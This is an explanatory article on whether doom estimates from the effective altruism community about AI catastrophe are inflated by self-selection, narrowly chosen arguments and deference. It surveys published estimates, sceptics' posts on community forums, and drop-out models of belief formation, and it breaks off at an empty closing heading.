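# Selection effects and shared reasoning as a criticism of AI doom estimates in effective altruism

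## What are AI doom estimates, and when does agreement count as evidence?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how money and working time can do the most good, and who donate or choose careers accordingly. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, and its members support work on global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. Many of them think the gravest possible catastrophe is one caused by advanced artificial intelligence, and the movement has supplied money and staff to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The movement and the field have long been linked. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024, shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The institute's staff included Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What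 We Can, whose members pledge to give to charity.

A doom estimate is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. People in effective altruism circles often give one, usually calling it p(doom). The shorthand seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site of the neighbouring rationalist community. Journalists began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

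Some forecasters and other sceptics inside effective altruism argue that the community's high estimates of AI doom partly reflect who joins, what members read and whom they trust. They therefore think agreement among members is weaker evidence than it looks. Whether they are right depends on what the estimates measure and when agreement counts as evidence.

### What the numbers refer to

Published estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks it is effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven well-known people, with the caution that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

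Those outcomes differ. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Existential catastrophe is the broadest term, covering extinction, permanent disempowerment and any other lasting ruin of humanity's prospects. One person can therefore hold several doom estimates without contradiction. The list has Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, at 46%, which is roughly the probability he gave in 2023 that humanity irreversibly wrecks its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 20% for an AI takeover.

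More recent figures also differ in what they mean. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News quoted his post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6% in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, then asked him exactly what the number covered.

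The other figures come from surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, one of a series the institute gives to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers that an audience at Harvard University gave researchers before the event began.

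| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | next ten years | none | over 10% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | late 2025 | misaligned AI kills all humans or radically disempowers them | no end date | none | 2.6% |
| Median LEAP expert | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | slow AI progress | 2% |
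| Median LEAP expert | May–June 2026 | the same catastrophe | by 2100 | rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% |
| Median LEAP expert | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | by 2050 | none | 62% |
| Median Harvard attendee | published 2026 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | no end date | question included the word "unimpeded" | 40–60% |

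Estimates depend most on the severity of the outcome. LEAP's experts gave a median 62% chance that by 2050 AI causes an event with either at least 50 deaths or at least $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, their median for the same year was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Press reports can obscure such differences in severity. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts in an MIT study saw a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A very expensive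 cyberattack in which nobody died would qualify, so the one-in-five figure is not a doom estimate.

Estimates also depend on the year they run to. In the rapid scenario, the median LEAP expert gave 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so a number quoted without its year can be misread by a factor of ten.

Overall estimates can also differ because forecasters expect different conditions. Suppose two forecasters both accept LEAP's medians for 2100, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and for simplicity treat these as the only two possibilities. If one gives rapid progress a 25% chance, her overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the other gives it a 75% chance, his is 8%. His estimate is twice hers, though they disagree only about how fast AI will improve.

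Harms objects to single p(doom) numbers for a related reason. The book's thesis is that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with modern methods, everyone dies. Someone could fully accept that thesis but report a low p(doom) because they expect governments to ban the technology. Harms thinks such a number is a bad reason to feel reassured, because it depends on a ban that people still have to bring about.

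How a person builds an estimate also affects it. Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities to get 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that someone builds AI capable of seizing power, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that people do not catch the danger and shut the systems down, and an 80% chance that the AI can then defeat humanity. Harms replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. He added that the same method can make an event look likely. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, its chance of dying at some point is 63%. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection and said that he had conditioned each stage on the ones before it. Both men's arithmetic is correct, but they disagree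 about whether a person can judge such stages one at a time. People who learned the same way of dividing up the problem will tend to share any error it introduces.

Differences in wording do not explain all of the disagreement. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%. The median LEAP expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2050 at 5%, even under rapid progress. The LEAP outcome includes Hubinger's and covers a longer period, so it should have the higher probability. Since Hubinger's number is higher, he and the median expert must disagree about the risk itself. The comparison with Bentham's Bulldog is less direct because he estimates deliberate misuse of AI separately, at 8%. If that danger does not overlap with the one in his other estimate, the two add up to 10.6%, close to Hubinger's figure. But his total has no end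 date and includes outcomes that people survive, so he is still more optimistic than Hubinger.

### How agreement can mislead

Agreement is good evidence when people have studied a question separately and weren't chosen for their answers. If two strangers each describe a red van leaving the scene of a burglary, their agreement is strong evidence because they are unlikely to have both invented the same van. The criticism of doom estimates combines three claims about how a community can fail to meet these conditions.

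One claim is that people in a group may agree because of how the group was selected. Nearly all members of a choir will say that singing is worth an evening a week, because those who disagreed have stopped coming. Their answers may be honest and independent, but they reveal little about what singing would do for the average person. Selection may also have affected the Harvard audience, whose members chose to attend and gave a median estimate of about 50%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered almost the same question, about the chance that advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median of 1,321 answers was 5%. The Harvard researchers list self-selection among the likely causes of this tenfold gap, along with the added word "unimpeded", the use of answer bins instead of free numbers, other differences between the two populations, and more than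 two years of AI progress between the surveys. These data don't show how much of the gap is due to selection.

Another claim concerns how arguments are selected. A couple viewing a house with the seller's agent may hear ten true statements about it and still think too highly of it, because the agent had no reason to mention the damp. The error comes from the selection of statements, so any other couple on the same tour would have made it too. Something similar can happen with AI risk if people who fear a catastrophe spend years writing out their reasons, while people who think the fear baseless work on other things. A newcomer who reads everything available then finds a detailed case for alarm and a thin case against it, because the worried people did more of the writing.

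The remaining claim is that estimates depend on one another. If four colleagues say that a meeting has moved to Thursday because they all read the same email, an error in the email makes all four wrong. Dependence can arise through a common source like this, or through deference, which means adopting or moving towards another person's belief because that person holds it. Some surveys create dependence on purpose. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own. This is a sensible way to get a considered group judgement, but the final answers should not be treated as 272 separate observations.

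These problems can occur separately and need different remedies. A random sample of the public avoids self-selection, but its members may all have read the same newspaper. A researcher who suspects that a community selects its members for their views can look for people who left, or survey a group that nobody joined because of its views. Neither step supplies missing arguments, which someone has to find or pay a capable sceptic to write. The simplest precaution against deference is to collect each person's estimate before they talk to each other.

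### Weaker support does not show that the risk is low

A father takes his daughter's temperature, and the thermometer reads 39°C. He then discovers that it is stuck at that reading. He has lost his evidence of a fever but has no new evidence that she is well. Epistemologists, following John Pollock, call such a discovery an undercutting defeater because it breaks the link between a piece of evidence and a conclusion. A reading of 37°C from a working thermometer would be a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion false.

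Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears that a dozen well-informed people accept it. If such agreement is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, her odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Later she learns that the dozen belong to a club that admits only people who accept the claim. They would have agreed whether or not it was true, so she returns to 10%. The admission policy gives her no reason to go lower. If the club instead attracts believers more than doubters but admits both, the agreement might still be twice as likely when the claim is true, and she would settle at about 18%.

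Many people, for example, keep the religion their parents raised them in, and *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* (Schoenfield, 2023) cites survey data on how often they do. A believer who reflects on this has reason to re-examine her grounds for her religion, but she has not learned that it is false.

The selection criticism of doom estimates is undercutting in the same way. If it succeeds, someone who held a high estimate only because many thoughtful effective altruists did must lower it to whatever her other reasons support. Someone who worked through the arguments has more support for her estimate, provided that the selection of arguments did not mislead her too. A sceptic who claims that the risk is 1% needs a separate case for that figure, such as an argument that AI systems will stay easy to control. The people who left the community may well have had such a case. If so, their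 reasons count against a high estimate, and others can inspect those reasons directly. Their departure alone shows only that the remaining members are a filtered group.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

Deference can make one opinion look like many, so effective altruists distinguish independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines the first as a belief formed without deferring to the beliefs of others. An all-things-considered belief allows for such deference. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave both kinds of estimate in a question-and-answer session in June 2024. He put the risk from AI above 50% on his own judgment, and at 10–20% once he took into account that other experts thought it was lower.

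The all-things-considered belief is usually the better guide for a decision, such as which career to take, because other people may have noticed something that the decision-maker missed. The independent impression is more useful for finding out what a group knows. Someone who averages Hinton's 10–20% with the estimates of the colleagues whose opinions led him to lower his own counts those colleagues twice. For this reason, *EA Concepts* advises people to share their first impressions in a discussion even after they have changed their minds, so that the others can learn as much as possible from what each has seen.

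People forming an independent impression disregard the fact that others believe something, but they can take those others' reasons into account. Two people can therefore report honest independent impressions and still share every mistake in a reading list they both used. Published figures often come without a label showing whether they are independent impressions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hinton at 10–20% without noting that he had already adjusted the number for what others think, alongside ten more figures from people who may or may not have done the same.

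## What have sceptics inside effective altruism argued?

Most of the internal criticism has appeared on the EA Forum, where sceptics write for people who already take AI risk seriously. Few of these sceptics call the danger imaginary. Some object to estimates that doom is almost certain, others to forecasts that human-level AI is only a few years away, and many to how members arrive at such beliefs.

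In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he was uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He suspected that selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on, and thought the community had problems in how its members form beliefs together. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts. For instance, the word "goal" fits a person well but a chess program only loosely. If an argument relies on such a word at several steps, its conclusion becomes less certain with each one, even when no single step looks wrong.

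Uncertainty of this kind is a reason to doubt any confident estimate, whether 80% or 0.1%. Sempere still thinks the risk is important. He rejects the view that catastrophe is almost certain, so a reader could accept everything he says and still agree with Hubinger that the chance is over 10%.

### Who joins

A computational physicist who writes on the forum used an invented example to show that even a large number of experts can be a filtered group. The physicist put the number of American physicists who believe in God at about 4,200, roughly a fifth of the profession. A website for religious intellectuals could therefore attract hundreds of them, and a poll could show that 95% of the site's physicists are believers. The physicist argued that LessWrong began largely as a gathering place for admirers of a long series of posts by Yudkowsky, and that people who disliked the posts had little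 reason to stay. The physicist therefore gives little weight to the remaining members' agreement with Yudkowsky's main ideas.

Lukas Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, and one of them voiced a related suspicion. This interviewee called AI safety "the perfect mind virus for people in tech", because its message is that what they already work on every day is the most important thing in history. Trötzmüller recruited through the movement's Reddit, Slack and Facebook groups, and accepted only people who doubted that general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction or who thought the movement overrated AI safety as a cause.

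People in tech are overrepresented on LessWrong. In a 2023 survey of its users, 56.5% of those who gave a profession worked with computers, while software engineers make up about 1.3% of the American population. These figures show selection by occupation, but it is unclear what they imply about doom estimates. Programmers may overrate the power of software, or they may notice sooner than others what it can do.

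A commenter on the physicist's essay objected that small, inward-looking groups can have great influence, citing the Vienna Circle, whose members reshaped philosophy between the world wars. Another commenter pointed out that the Circle eventually abandoned its project under criticism from outsiders. Its history therefore supports the claim that small groups can be influential, but gives little reason to trust their conclusions.

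### Which arguments people hear

Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees complained that the discussion was too narrow, and one found it too focused on arguments from Yudkowsky. LessWrong carries far more arguments that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) will be hard than that it will be easy. One sceptical reader saw a selection effect in this imbalance, but also recognised that readers may be picking out good arguments, and that the good ones may mostly favour the worried side. Encyclopedias of astronomy contain few arguments for a flat Earth for the same reason. A count of posts fits both explanations, so telling them apart would require comparing the best arguments on each side.

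One forum member argued that selection may also remove arguments for alarm. A researcher might discover that building a lethal AI takes only a few solvable steps. This would be an excellent reason to raise one's doom estimate, but explaining it would mean telling everyone how to build the AI, so a responsible researcher would keep quiet. The forum member approved of this silence, but warned people who base their estimates on other people's opinions that the public case for high risk leaves out whatever is too dangerous to publish.

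How much this matters depends on how often people stay silent. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that someone has found such a shortcut. If a finder would publish it four times out of five, the absence of any published shortcut should lower her estimate to about 17%. If a finder would publish it only one time in ten, her estimate should fall only to about 47%, so the absence should hardly reassure her.

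She has no reason to go above 50% in either case. The argument makes silence weaker evidence of safety, but it gives no evidence that a shortcut exists. Because nobody else can inspect a withheld argument, the person withholding it may be wrong about its strength. An outsider who hears only that secret reasons exist can't tell whether they are good.

The same forum member also argued that if somebody had published a shortcut years ago, people might have used it, and nobody would now be alive. Survivors should therefore expect to find few old, public shortcuts, even if shortcuts are easy to discover. This reasoning applies only to shortcuts that people could have used with the computers and methods of the time, so it has little bearing on dangers that depend on more advanced AI.

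### Whom members trust

The most common complaint is about deference, and most of the evidence for it is personal testimony. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees worried that the belief that AI is the most likely existential risk goes back to a few thinkers whom effective altruists respect, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The interviewee thought that people outside the movement do not seem to reach this belief by themselves, and accepted that AGI poses some risk but suspected that an echo chamber had exaggerated it. In the same year, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should give less weight to Yudkowsky's estimates.

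A university student who had helped run a training programme for alignment researchers planned a career recruiting and supporting them, then noticed that the plan rested partly on "believing whatever high-status EAs believe". Opinions about which research was promising had come entirely from one circle in Berkeley, California. The student wanted to spend some months checking the assumptions before going further, but did not conclude that the risk was low.

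The student also feared that everyone in the movement might assume somebody else had worked out the big questions. A junior member trusts a large funder, an employee of the funder trusts its head, and perhaps nobody has done the work. One reply gave this fear some support. Its writer, who works on preventing biological catastrophes, had spent dozens of hours, but not hundreds, on several large strategic questions in that field and had reached working hypotheses. Anyone who treated these as settled would trust them more than the writer did. The reply was about biology, so it isn't evidence of how carefully the movement's leaders have examined AI.

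Other commenters defended some deference, since nobody has time to investigate every important question. One admitted they had believed for years that the Earth is round without knowing the arguments. The difficulty is choosing whom to trust. The student had supposed that effective altruists were the largest and smartest group of experts on whether AI might cause extinction. One commenter thought this was true by default, because other people had given the question little thought. Another replied that prophets of doom have also spent more time than anyone else thinking about the end of the world.

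Sceptics also defer to other people's judgement. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought AI safety was overrated because the people already working on it were so impressive that they would prevent the disaster. Another was reassured by a report that 41% of AI researchers thought safety already received enough attention. Deference can therefore lower concern as well as raise it, and a critic who discounts borrowed opinions has to discount these too.

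### Bouchard and the dispute over outside experts

Yarrow Bouchard, who once helped run a university effective altruism group, mainly criticises forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (December 2025), she asked members to re-examine how they form beliefs, including members who know little about AGI and simply trust that the community is probably right. She expects people to build AGI eventually if science keeps advancing, but thinks it is a long way off.

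Bouchard cited an early 2025 survey to show how far the movement had drifted from outside opinion. In it, 76% of AI experts thought current approaches unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. A commenter replied that "unlikely" may well mean a chance above 10%, which would be enough to justify the movement's spending on AI. The survey does suggest that confident forecasts of imminent AGI were a minority view among those experts. But they were judging the methods of early 2025, and AI has advanced considerably since then. They were also asked about capability, not about how dangerous AGI would be. If AGI is far off, a doom estimate for the next ten years should fall sharply, while one with no end date might barely change.

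A month earlier, in *Disciplined iconoclasm*, Bouchard had compared expert opinion to the stock market. Share prices are often wrong, but few investors beat the market, because finding even one mistake that other traders have missed takes a lot of research. She thinks effective altruists disagree with experts on too many questions at once. This is compatible with the complaint that they defer too much, because a person can trust friends heavily and outside experts hardly at all. A group of such people will agree with one another while disagreeing with everyone else.

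In the comments, Bouchard went further and wrote that many members had apparently never heard the case against reaching AGI by scaling up today's systems. A researcher with about ten publications on AI disagreed, pointing to an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon, gave a 30–40% chance that the current approach would peter out within a few years. Bouchard called the interview one of the few serious discussions of the question she had seen in the movement, but objected to Kokotajlo's expectation that researchers would overcome any such obstacle within another five to ten years. The interview shows that at least one prominent and worried forecaster had considered the doubt, but the exchange offers only two people's impressions of how many ordinary members have heard it.

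### Evidence beyond personal experience

The physicist's essay is mainly about recruitment, Sempere's doubts include the selection of arguments, and the student and Bouchard are concerned with trust. Trötzmüller's interviewees raised all three concerns, but he invited people who already thought the worry about AI was overblown, and he did not count how often each argument came up. His interviews therefore show what some sceptics believe, but not how common those beliefs are. Trötzmüller began the interviews believing that AGI posed a substantial existential risk this century, and they did not meaningfully change his mind.

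Six in ten of Trötzmüller's interviewees had spent 50 hours or less on AI safety. He had also met sceptics who gave up on the subject before finding existing replies to their objections. The economist Philip Trammell has modelled how early departures like these can leave mostly believers among the well informed. Trötzmüller's figures fit that idea, but he interviewed no believers for comparison, and believers may have spent just as little time on the subject before making up their minds.

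*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what might go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to standard views than expected, and found the field more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think. This disagreement is evidence that specialists do not all simply repeat a few famous thinkers. It is weaker evidence against the narrower suspicion that their belief in a high risk has a shared source, because people can agree about the danger and still disagree about its details.

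Votes on the forum give a rough idea of how members receive criticism. By early October 2026, Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* had 8 points and 31 comments, and her post on the AI bubble had 39 points and 76 comments. Members were evidently willing to argue with her, but low scores can still limit how many people see a post, since the forum displays posts with more votes more prominently. The scores may also reflect her manner. One member who asked others not to downvote her said she had changed their mind considerably, but called her style a bit abrasive.

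In November 2025 Bouchard reported a flaw in a LEAP survey, which led the Forecasting Research Institute to change how its report worded one of the 18 questions. In May 2026 she proposed that effective altruist organisations pay experts to review their draft papers and research proposals.

A commenter on the student's essay had suggested a more thorough use of money, with cryptocurrency as an example. The commenter wanted to hear less from people who had chosen to work in crypto and more from smart, ethical people paid enough to study it deeply, whether they expected to find a swindle or a revolution. In AI risk, such payments would keep doubters working on a question they might otherwise abandon, provided that the funder paid them the same whatever they concluded.

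## How can drop-out leave mostly believers among the well informed?

Paying doubters to keep studying a question is most useful if their early departure distorts the opinions of those who remain. Trammell's model shows how this can happen even when everyone is honest and nobody copies anyone else. In September 2025, the LessWrong user Noosphere89 (2025) quoted the central passage of Trammell's essay *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* in a post of the same name and started a discussion of it. Trammell's examples of claims the effect might favor are that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent, and that Sikhism is true.

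### How the filter works

In the model, people come across an unusual claim and hear a first round of arguments. Each listener perceives the round's true strength plus a random error, and the errors average zero, so listeners as a whole neither overrate nor underrate it. People who find the round too weak lose interest and leave. The others stay interested and tell an advocate what still bothers them. The advocate replies with a second round of arguments, and the process repeats. Because of this drop-out filter, later arguments reach only the people who found the earlier ones strong enough to keep listening.

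Once some listeners have left, the errors of those who remain no longer average zero. Suppose a round deserves 5 points out of 10, and five listeners misjudge it by −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 points, so they rate it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If only those who give it at least 5 stay, the three who stay rate it 6 on average, a point too high, and the two who leave rate it 3.5 on average, a point and a half too low.

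In an invented example with five rounds, 1,000 people start and 60% of listeners accept each round. Only those who accept all five believe the claim.

| Round | People who hear it | Accept | Leave | Share of its hearers who end up believing the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 8% |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 | 13% |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 | 22% |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 | 36% |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 | 60% |

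The last column is based on the same 78 believers in every row. They make up 60% of those who heard the whole case, but only 8% of those who began. An advocate might say that most people who have engaged with the arguments agree. That is true if "engaged" means hearing all five rounds, but false if it means hearing four.

The advocate can also truthfully say that most doubters have not heard the full case, since 870 of the 922 left before round five. But this is poor evidence that the rounds they missed would have changed their minds, because in the example a doubter who stayed to the end would still have rejected at least one round that the claim depends on.

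The example assumes that every round has the same chance of success with any audience, so a random group of newcomers would accept round five 60% of the time, just as the 130 survivors do. The gap between 60% and 8% arises only because belief requires accepting all five rounds. If round five alone were enough to establish the claim, 60% of a random audience would believe it too, and drop-out would not have distorted anything. The model therefore fits best where a conclusion needs every part of the case, as with the five stages that Bentham's Bulldog multiplied together.

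Real audiences also differ in temperament. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 are receptive people who accept each argument with a probability of 80%, while the other 500 accept each with a probability of 40%. The first argument still persuades 60% of the audience. By round five, however, about 205 receptive people and 13 of the others remain, so 78% of the audience accepts an argument that would persuade 60% of a random group. Even a single late argument's success therefore depends on who is still listening as well as on the argument itself.

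### Long chains of plausible steps

Trammell thinks the effect may be more disturbing when advocates present their case as a long, loose inference. Each step seems plausible, but people drop out at random places along the way. Suppose a case has ten steps, and 90% of the remaining listeners accept each one. The share who accept all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Of 1,000 people, about 349 reach the conclusion and 651 drop out.

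The doubters leave at different steps, 100 at the first, 90 at the second, and so on down to 39 at the tenth. Any doubter a believer talks to has rejected a step that nine in ten of the people who heard it accepted. Even the most common objection is held by only 100 of the 651 doubters. The believers therefore feel very secure, because they know that almost everyone who has heard the reply to any given objection thinks the objection fails. Yet about two-thirds of the people who started do not accept the conclusion.

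This pattern can occur whether the conclusion is true or false. Perhaps all ten steps are sound, and each listener has a one-in-ten chance of misunderstanding each one. Then the 651 doubters are wrong, each because of a single slip. Or perhaps each step has only a 90% chance of being true, and most listeners treat that as good enough. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs them all, it has a 35% chance of being true, and the 349 believers are far too confident. The number of people who accept each step can be the same in both cases. It would help to ask the believers how likely they think each step is if the earlier ones are true, not just whether they accept it.

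### What a believer's agreement is still worth

The filter weakens the evidence from agreement but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose, again with invented rates, that listeners accept each round with a probability of 70% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. A likelihood ratio compares the two cases by measuring how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The table below shows how each of four observations, taken one at a time, would change the belief of an observer who starts at 10%.

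| Observation | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | The observer's 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who hears round five accepts it | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 13% |
| A random newcomer accepts all five rounds | 16.8% | 3.1% | 5.4 | 37% |
| A random newcomer leaves at some point | 83.2% | 96.9% | 0.86 | 9% |
| Exactly six of ten people who hear round five accept it | 20.0% | 20.5% | 0.98 | 10% |

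The same believer can provide a ratio of 1.4 or 5.4, depending on how the observer found her. If he looks among people who are hearing round five, he already knows that she accepted the first four rounds, because everyone there did, so he learns only from her fifth acceptance. If he instead picks her at random before she has heard any arguments and follows her to the end, he learns from all five acceptances. Each has a ratio of 1.4, and the five multiply to about 5.4.

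Most people leave whether the claim is true or false, so departures are weak evidence against it. When six out of ten people accept the last round, the observer learns almost nothing, because 60% is midway between the acceptance rates for a true claim and a false one.

He would learn much more from a count of everyone who started. Out of 1,000 newcomers, about 168 would accept all five rounds of a true claim, compared with 31 for a false one. But usually nobody knows how many people read a first article about AI risk and then dropped the subject. We would expect a community of 168 believers if 1,000 people had looked into a true claim, or if about 5,400 had looked into a false one.

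These figures depend on several assumptions. The ratio of 5.4 requires a person's errors in one round to be unrelated to her errors in the next. If a single mistaken belief about how computers work leads her to accept all five rounds, her five acceptances provide little more evidence than one would. The six-in-ten calculation also assumes that the ten listeners judged separately. Both calculations treat the acceptance rates for true and false claims as known, but in practice the observer has to guess them. If skilled advocates could win 65% acceptance for a false claim in each round, the ratio would be only about 1.4 even for a random newcomer who accepted all five rounds.

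### Weak openings and missing critics

People who leave early never criticise the later arguments. In a Twitter exchange that Noosphere89 copied into the comments, 1a3orn concluded from this that a movement with a worse argument at one stage will meet fewer objections at later stages.

In the example with five rounds, 522 people accept the first round and reject a later one. If the movement replaces the first round with a bad argument that only 10% accept, and keeps the other four, that number falls to 87. The later rounds then have a sixth as many informed critics, though they are no stronger.

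1a3orn compared this to an advance-fee scam, in which a stranger promises a fortune to anyone who first sends a smaller sum. An implausible opening can help the scammer, because it puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay. 1a3orn suggested that a rude leader can benefit in a similar way. Few outsiders bother to read the leader's work, and the followers take the lack of rebuttals as a sign that nobody can refute it. 1a3orn thought belief systems with this structure would tend to survive whether or not their members intended it. Noosphere89 had been thinking of people who sincerely want the truth, and argued that the filter makes extreme claims hard for them to evaluate too.

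Neither of them offered data. Their exchange gives good reason not to treat a shortage of rebuttals as proof that an argument is strong, but it does not show that the case for AI doom opens with a bad argument or that its later steps are false. A sound but difficult opening would drive away potential critics just as quickly. For example, few people can point out an error in an advanced physics textbook, mainly because few get through the introductory one. Sceptics can also lose critics if they write so scornfully that the people best able to correct them stop reading.

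### When only a few people can judge

Believers might answer that they are the people who understood the arguments. Noosphere89's addition to the model explains why outsiders would find this hard to check. If ability has a heavy-tailed distribution, a few people contribute far more to a field than almost everyone else. A small group with an extreme view might then be the few who can follow a difficult argument, or people misled by the filter.

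Suppose that 50 of 1,000 newcomers are exceptionally good judges, who are right about each round 95% of the time. The other 950 are right half the time. If the claim is true, about 39 of the good judges and 30 of the others accept all five rounds. If it is false, about 30 of the others still remain, but almost certainly none of the good judges. An outsider who could identify the 50 good judges would only have to check whether they had stayed. An outsider who can't identify them sees a small group of confident people in both cases. He needs evidence of their judgement other than their agreement with the claim, such as how well they have done on other hard questions.

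To support the idea that ability is so unevenly distributed, Noosphere89 quotes an unnamed speaker who sees a strong, apparently exponential relationship between ability and scientific output. The speaker thinks the effect is steepest in mathematics and theoretical physics, and expects a weaker correlation in machine learning because experiments and engineering have contributed so much there. The quotation therefore supports Noosphere89's argument less well for AI than for physics.

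The critics' weak responses had partly persuaded one commenter, and Noosphere89 replied that people can get only "a very limited amount of evidence from arguments". This is too broad, because the filter limits what an observer can infer from other people finding an argument convincing. It has much less effect on a reader who can check the argument herself. A mathematical proof that only eight people finish reading is still a proof, and a ninth reader can verify it. Arguments about AI doom are harder to check than proofs, so a reader may have to give other people's reactions more weight.

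### People who lose interest gradually

In Trammell's model, people leave suddenly after one argument disappoints them. Charlie Steiner commented that people may instead engage with all the arguments at different rates, until some get fed up with the whole subject. Steiner suspected this would make little difference to the outcome.

Mathematical work on learning gives this suspicion some support. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) studied the hot stove effect, in which people avoid something after a bad first experience and so never discover that the experience was unrepresentative. Earlier theory assumed that people avoid the thing completely, but Denrell showed that a bias remains even if they only sample it less.

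In his main illustration, a learner tries something twice, with results that vary at random around a true average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times; otherwise, only once more. After a good start that averages +1, the expected average of all twelve results is about 0.17. After an equally bad start of −1, the expected average of all three results is −0.67. Although each learner simply averages the results they saw, the final average across all learners is −0.14, and nearly 59% of them end up below zero.

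If the results represent how convincing a person finds successive articles about AI risk, those who dislike the first two read few more, while those who like them read many. Splitting Denrell's average between the two groups shows that the heavy readers overrate the case by 0.09 on average and the light readers underrate it by 0.38. These errors are in the same directions as in Trammell's model, but here the light readers' error is four times the heavy readers', because light readers have had less opportunity to correct a misleading first impression.

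This is a point in the believers' favour, though it relies on fair samples. The heavy readers correct their early error because their ten extra articles are as likely to disappoint them as to impress them. If worried people wrote nearly everything available, those articles might all repeat the original error. Denrell's results also concern repeated draws from a single distribution, whereas a body of arguments can contain one decisive article among many weak ones. The results show that light readers can have the larger error, but not that they do on AI.

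Light readers can end up with mostly low beliefs even if they allow for how little they have read. Denrell also considered Bayesian learners, who start with a reasonable expectation and give small samples less weight. Their beliefs are correct on average over many different questions, but on most of those questions they end up below their starting expectation. A smaller number of high beliefs makes up the difference.

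### From belief to doom estimates

The models with several rounds sort people into believers and doubters, but a doom estimate is a probability. Someone may find AI risk worth studying without thinking catastrophe is likely. The size of the distortion depends on how high a person's estimate has to be before they decide to stay.

If nine newcomers give AI doom a probability of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, their median is 5%. If only those with an estimate of at least 1% stay, seven remain and their median is 10%. If only those with an estimate of at least 10% stay, four remain and their median is 30%. The community's median rises in both cases, although nobody has changed their mind.

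Effective altruists have a reason to stay involved if their estimates are low, because many of them think that even a 1% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of work. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, reviewed a book on the subject and put the chance at 2.6%. The filter should therefore be weaker than in a group that admitted only people who expected doom. But those with low estimates may be less willing to spend a career on the problem, so the filter could be stronger among full-time AI safety researchers than among members who discuss the subject in their spare time.

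### Hearing from people who would have left

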